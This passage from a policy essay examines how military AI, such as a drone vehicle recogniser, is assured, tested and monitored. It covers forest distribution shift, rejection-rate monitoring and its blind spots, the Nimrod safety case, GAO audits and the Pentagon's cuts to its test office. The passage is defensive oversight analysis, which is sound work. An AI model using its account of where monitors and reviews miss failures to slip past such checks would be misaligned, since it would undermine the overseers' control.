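| Security: an enemy can't secretly change the software or easily fool the model | The system rejects unauthorised software, and an outside team spent four weeks attacking it | The enemy may know a trick that the team didn't try |

The argument has to explain why these results should hold during the deployment. In testing, the recogniser did about equally well in two deserts that had supplied no training images, which is a reason to expect similar results in another desert. The testers also planted flags taken from the recogniser's own past mistakes, rather than easy ones, which answers the defeater about white buses.

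If the trials were independent, the results would support each error limit with 95% confidence. Either limit could still be wrong, so the combined figure of one in 1,000 would have at least 90% confidence, not 95%. The vehicles were clustered at 60 sites, so the trials were not fully independent and the confidence is lower still. Someone reading only the top claim would miss this, so the document that the approving official signs should state the lower confidence.

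Suppose the brigade's drones pass over 5,000 civilian vehicles in six months. At the limit of the claim, the operators would approve five of them. If the second source catches nine in ten of those mistakes, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about

$$1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.39$$

Under MIL-STD-882E, a 39% chance of killing someone by mistake would be a high risk, and the service's head of acquisition would have to decide whether to accept it. In Britain, the rating would probably be severe or critical, so the decision would go to the second permanent secretary or a minister. Officials in either country could reasonably refuse, or demand a better second source, even if the assurance case was sound.

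### From desert to forest

If the brigade moves to a forest three months later, the assurance case no longer applies, even though the software, the operators and the test results are the same.

The claim about data fails first, because none of the 40,000 images shows a vehicle under trees. The recogniser has never had to distinguish a tank's outline from branches and shadows. Suppose it now wrongly flags 8% of civilian vehicles and finds only 60% of armoured ones. The operators also see less of each vehicle, and approve 20% of the wrong flags. Together they approve

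$$0.08 \times 0.20 = 0.016$$

or 16 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles. Over 5,000 vehicles, that is 80 wrongful approvals instead of five. The second source may get worse too, if it is a satellite photograph and trees hide the vehicle.

The brigade might not notice for some time, because the recogniser would still draw boxes and report high confidence, and the signed case would still give an error rate of one in 1,000. That rate came from accurate tests, but they were done in a different place. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that operating conditions can differ from those in field tests in ways that undermine arguments based on testing alone.

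The evidence about protection against unauthorised software still applies in a forest, as does the evidence that operators were trained to use the screen. Testers would need new images, new trials of the model and new tests of the operators. In the meantime, the brigade could run the recogniser without letting anyone act on its flags, and compare the flags with what patrols find on the ground. It could instead use the flags only to choose where to send another drone.

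### What has to continue after fielding

A move to a forest would take the system outside the area marked in its operating envelope, but many changes can happen inside that area. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that assurance has to address distribution shift and monitoring as well as accuracy in a fixed test. JSP 936 requires units to monitor both the environment and the AI's performance.

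How often operators reject flags is one signal that is easy to monitor. Suppose they normally reject 10 in every 100 flags, and the drones produce 100 flags a week. If 18 or more rejections in a week trigger a retest, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one week in 100. If the true rejection rate doubled, the unit would have a 73% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance by the end of the second.

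This signal misses two important failures. Operators who have stopped checking will reject fewer flags, so an unusually low number of rejections should also raise an alarm. Operators also can't reject a flag that the recogniser never raised, so someone has to examine a sample of the video it did not flag.

Other triggers don't need statistics:

| Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- |
| New software or a new camera | Rerun every scenario that has caused a failure, then run new trials before use |
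| New terrain, season or type of netting | Stop using flags for targeting until testers extend the case |
| Wrongful approval of a civilian vehicle | Suspend use for targeting until investigators find the cause |
| Evidence reaches its expiry date | Stop, unless the approving official renews the case after new tests |

Incident reports should go to every unit that has the same version of the system. They should include near misses, such as a bus that the operator approved as a target but the targeting team rejected. Near misses are much more common than wrongful strikes and often have the same causes.

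Different evidence needs different expiry dates. Measurements of a camera might stay valid for years, but evidence about camouflage may last only months because the enemy changes it on purpose. If a case expires while the brigade is in the middle of a battle, officials might renew it without retesting. Starting the new tests two months before the expiry date would make that less likely.

Somebody also needs the power to stop the system quickly. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires the unit to take it out of use until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. It would be sensible to let any operator or commander restrict the recogniser, but to let only the official who accepted the risk restore it. Contracts also need to secure access to the supplier's model and data, because testers can't check an update properly without it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense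 Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that Britain redesign its contracts to match how AI works.

### The Nimrod objection

The strongest objection to assurance cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years.

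Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found it and prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards on its list still open.

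The same could easily happen with AI. A brigade commander wants the recogniser next month, the supplier wants to be paid, and the people writing the case work for one of them. They can choose an easy operating envelope, plant errors that are easy to find and describe every gap as minor. Powell and Oswald (2024), writing about AI in British national security, include the warning that assurance can easily become rubber-stamping if the organisation buying the system doesn't scrutinise it closely. A long assurance case may then do harm by giving officials more confidence than they would have had without it.

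Independent review, the usual remedy, is not enough on its own. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised. Reviewers also need the raw test data, enough time, and the authority to stop approval. They should see the case while the design can still change, because any objection looks like obstruction once a brigade is waiting for delivery.

A better protection is to make people search for evidence against the case. One team could be assigned to find places where the recogniser fails and be judged by how many it finds. Language models can help by suggesting defeaters. AI generated one set of 171 from the assurance cases for a car's cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* concerns how to judge the quality of such suggestions, which matters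 because a long list of weak objections could make the good ones hard to find. A language model also could not take into account that the brigade's second source is three years old unless someone had written it down.

Officials can roughly check the assurance process by counting how often a review stops a system, narrows its operating envelope or leads to a new test. If 50 cases in a row pass unchanged, the most likely explanation is that the reviewers aren't looking hard enough.

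## Do armed forces meet these requirements?

Outsiders can't say how many military AI systems meet the requirements, because armed forces publish very few test results. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and it suggests the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it is building the capacity to check it. Since May 2025, the Pentagon has cut its operational test office by more than half and told its staff to adopt new AI models within 30 days of release.

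### Ten projects out of 378

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon in February. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organisations, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one project. Some of the projects recognise targets automatically, and at least one uses AI agents.

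The survey asked how far each project followed six "tenets" that the deputy secretary set out in a 2021 memo. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, purchasing, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
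| Do the project's requirements align with the tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Does your guidance set up bodies to oversee AI? | 9 had done so or started |

Any system that goes into battle carries risks, so the six offices that had identified some were doing their job. The four that had found none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were in early stages. An early project might also not have settled who will monitor it. But "don't know" is a poor answer even at that stage, because monitoring needs recorders and data links, which are expensive to add to a finished weapon.

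Ten projects can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the true share. The sample was not random, and GAO warned against generalising from it. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon's current AI strategy, so it can't show what that strategy has changed.

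Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, so the four projects without matching requirements hadn't necessarily broken any rule. The tenets are also much more general than the Pentagon's testing rules. A project could follow all six with far too few trials, or have excellent test data and never mention the tenets. The survey is therefore better evidence of how seriously offices take the policy than of whether their systems are safe.

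Some of the written answers describe practical obstacles that more enthusiasm for the tenets wouldn't remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where much military AI presumably runs. The Air Force complained that companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

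### The people responsible for responsible AI

The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its responsible-AI division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while they restructured the division. Even ten people would have been a small staff for 378 projects. However, the armed services and agencies do most of the work, and the division mainly supplies guidance and tools.

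The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said they had problems during the gap that meetings could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. The council now meets again, but Bot Mutiny reports that it still has no charter setting its duties or meeting schedule. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished.

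GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR. That was only eight days after the report came out, so it is too early to conclude much from the delay.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the head of research and engineering. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who founded the office's predecessor, told Breaking Defense (2025) that such a move signals to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let the office "move much more quickly".

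Shanahan's prediction looks wrong about AI in general, given how hard the Pentagon has pushed it since, but it may have been right about checking that AI is adopted responsibly. The same office must both speed up adoption and make sure it is done responsibly, and the work of speeding it up has a deadline and the defence secretary's attention.

### Cuts to the operational test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, had 126 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered it to drop any work that was redundant or that no law required. Within weeks it was down to 30 posts. Tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show a partial recovery, to 45, by January 2026. The recovery was uneven:

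| Civilian posts by area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The cyber testing team is almost back to its old size, which should help in testing how well AI systems withstand attacks. The air and land teams, which would presumably oversee tests of an AI pilot and a system that recognises armoured vehicles, are still less than half their old size.

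The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some of that drop came from programmes ending or merging rather than from the cuts. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post would rise from about two before the cuts to nearly four at 45 posts. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, and jamming is among the conditions in which AI weapons most need testing.

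Other changes made the remaining work harder. The Pentagon stopped a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which kept the test data, and staff lost access to it for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies. According to an August letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), those deputies had given the office a more equal standing with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

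Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to troops sooner. GAO agreed that it had streamlined some processes. GAO's main warning, that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, is based on statements from the test office's staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in keeping it. GAO's public summary gives no example of a weapon in which this has happened, though undocumented faults would be hard to find.

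Fast-track programmes are probably the bigger gap for AI. The Pentagon has a route called the "middle tier of acquisition" for prototypes and weapons it wants quickly. Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, Scanlon reports. Test staff told GAO they feared the armed services might use the route to avoid operational testing.

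### Testing policy was out of date before the cuts

Restoring the lost posts wouldn't be enough, because the Pentagon's test policies are also poorly suited to AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared those policies with the practices of companies that get complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated short cycles, continually ask users for feedback, and use digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers update as the real one changes.

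GAO found some of this in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs, but little in its policies for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most of the department's weapons spending. Repeated short tests matter most for systems that developers keep retraining, such as an AI pilot.

The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy's testers to plan for continuous feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026. Their target dates run from the end of 2026 to January 2028, by which time a developer who retrained a recogniser every month would have produced another 22 versions.

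### The case for speed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts the department on a "wartime footing" and calls for an "AI-first" force. According to Kane and Chaudhry, its main tools are a requirement to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release and a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. The board can presumably waive the requirements in the Pentagon's own manual on testing AI.

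The strategy also redefined "responsible AI" to include using models without suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. Such limits are the central issue in the department's dispute with Anthropic.

Hegseth gave the reasoning in a speech that month. He said military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, in which the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He complained that the department's committees worked in cycles of months and years.

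There is a serious argument against delay because it also leads to deaths, though nobody investigates the ones an earlier system would have prevented. The Air Force credits its automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 pilots since 2014, so at least one would probably have died if it had been fielded a year later. An enemy with faster targeting may also destroy a unit that is still waiting for its software. And every weapon is imperfect, so a force that insisted on perfect alignment would never field anything.

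Whether Hegseth is right in a given case depends on numbers he didn't give. Suppose new software would save two soldiers' lives a month, and a full test would delay it by three months. Six soldiers would die during the delay whom the software would have saved. Suppose the software may also have a fault that would kill 100 people, and the full test would certainly find it. With a two-week test, one soldier would die instead of six, but the test would have only an even chance of finding the fault.

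| Chance of a serious fault | Net lives saved by the full test | Net lives saved by the two-week test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 − 6 = −1 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| 20% | 20 − 6 = 14 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If the chance is 5%, fielding the software at once is better than running the full test, as Hegseth would expect. If it is 20%, the full test is much better. The short test is better than no test in both cases. But without testing, nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 20%, so people who want to skip the test have to guess the number that would justify skipping it. The calculation also treats soldiers and civilians alike, whereas the law of war requires feasible precautions for civilians even when those precautions slow an attack.

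### What Kane and Chaudhry object to

Kane and Chaudhry agree with much of this. They call the removal of old barriers long overdue and want the department to spread AI widely. But they object that it has sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May the department went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks, with no matching growth in testers, test facilities or lawyers. If each supplier released a major model every two months, testers would face 48 evaluations a year, almost one a week.

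A presidential memorandum in June had the same weakness. It made assurance one of its four pillars but didn't assign the work to an office or provide money for it. It kept the 30-day deadline.

Thirty days is long enough for some tests but not others. Testers running ten automated trials a day could put a planning agent through 299 trials in that time, enough to set an upper limit of one in 100 on its error rate if none fails. But testing whether reviewers catch errors that occur once in 1,000 recommendations takes about 50,000 recommendations, or 50 days for a team that reviews 1,000 a day.

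Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste is self-defeating, because operators will bypass a system that nobody has properly tested. That may happen, but the Iran campaign suggests that operators may also trust a system too much, as some staff reportedly did with Maven. Kane and Chaudhry's reliability figures are weaker evidence. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made things up in 27% to 85% of short factual answers. Those models are now old, and a model that can look things up in a database should do better than one answering from memory.

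The Pentagon's strategy set July as the deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects. The department missed that deadline and, as of August, had not said where the projects stood. Slow testing may not have caused the delay.

### Can testing be both faster and better?

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made proposals for this two months before the cuts to the test office. Several would save time directly. The Pentagon could give programmes and contractors shared, validated simulators, so that they don't each build their own. It could relax test safety rules written for crewed aircraft, since nobody dies when a small drone crashes on an empty range. And it could put operators alongside developers early, when mistakes are cheapest to fix.

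Other proposals would make the tests more informative. CNAS wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI". It also wants officials to turn principles into measures that a tester can check, which would help the four projects in GAO's survey whose requirements didn't match the tenets. For example, officials could replace "users should be able to trust it", which is too vague to test, with "operators catch at least 90% of planted errors".

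Most of this is sensible, and it fits GAO's finding that fast companies test earlier and more often. The shared simulator needs some care, because if every programme trains and tests against the same model of the enemy, one wrong assumption will end up in all of them. Building these tools and keeping them accurate is also difficult for an office that has just lost most of its specialists. The proposals would probably save money eventually, but the department would have to spend some first.

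### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's written rules, in JSP 936, are stricter, but its armed forces are also moving quickly. The British Army signed contracts for Asgard, a targeting network that uses AI, in January 2025 and was testing it in Estonia by May. That year the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its responsible-AI work, which it describes as laying the groundwork. The description is candid, but a ministry's account of its own work is weaker evidence than an outside audit. A British equivalent of GAO's survey might well find the same gaps.

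NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, and called the purchase one of the quickest in its history. Allied headquarters therefore depend partly on American testing of a closely related product. The results may not carry over, because the headquarters have different data, staff and procedures.

China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's audits. Chinese state media reported in 2021 that air force pilots were losing simulated dogfights to AI, but simulated wins are weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a real aircraft. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, found defence experts worried about unreliable AI and poor military data, much as American testers are. This matters for Hegseth's race because a rival that quickly fields unreliable weapons is less of a threat than one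 whose weapons work. American officials may have secret intelligence about which kind of rival China is, but the public case for speed doesn't include any.

### What secrecy hides

Officials told GAO that the Pentagon's count of 378 AI uses is probably too low. In 2022 GAO found that an earlier inventory left out all classified projects, so outsiders are least likely to hear about the systems where mistakes would be deadliest.

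Until this summer, the test office's annual reports were one of the few public sources on whether weapons worked. The office published the latest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March. By the end of July, its director, Amy Henninger, had ordered 25 years of reports removed because other countries could use AI to search them for weaknesses, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg.

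The worry is reasonable, because a language model can read 25 years of reports in minutes and connect a radar fault in one with a software delay in another, which few human analysts would have had the patience to do. But the reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary would already have copies. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August with only the links missing, and reposted them. Removing the old reports therefore hides little from China. Withholding new ones would keep a good deal of information from Congress's constituents and from allies who buy the same weapons, and the law also requires an unclassified version.

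Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the Pentagon tests its AI. Classified programmes may have run thousands of careful trials, and critics who assume otherwise are guessing. But when officials say that testing is rigorous, nobody outside can check the results. For most military AI, the public doesn't know the error rate, how often operators catch mistakes, or whether any system has ever failed a test so badly that someone stopped it. The Pentagon could answer the last question by publishing how many AI systems it tests each year, how many fail, and how many of those it fields anyway. An enemy couldn't use these counts to work out how to beat any of the systems.
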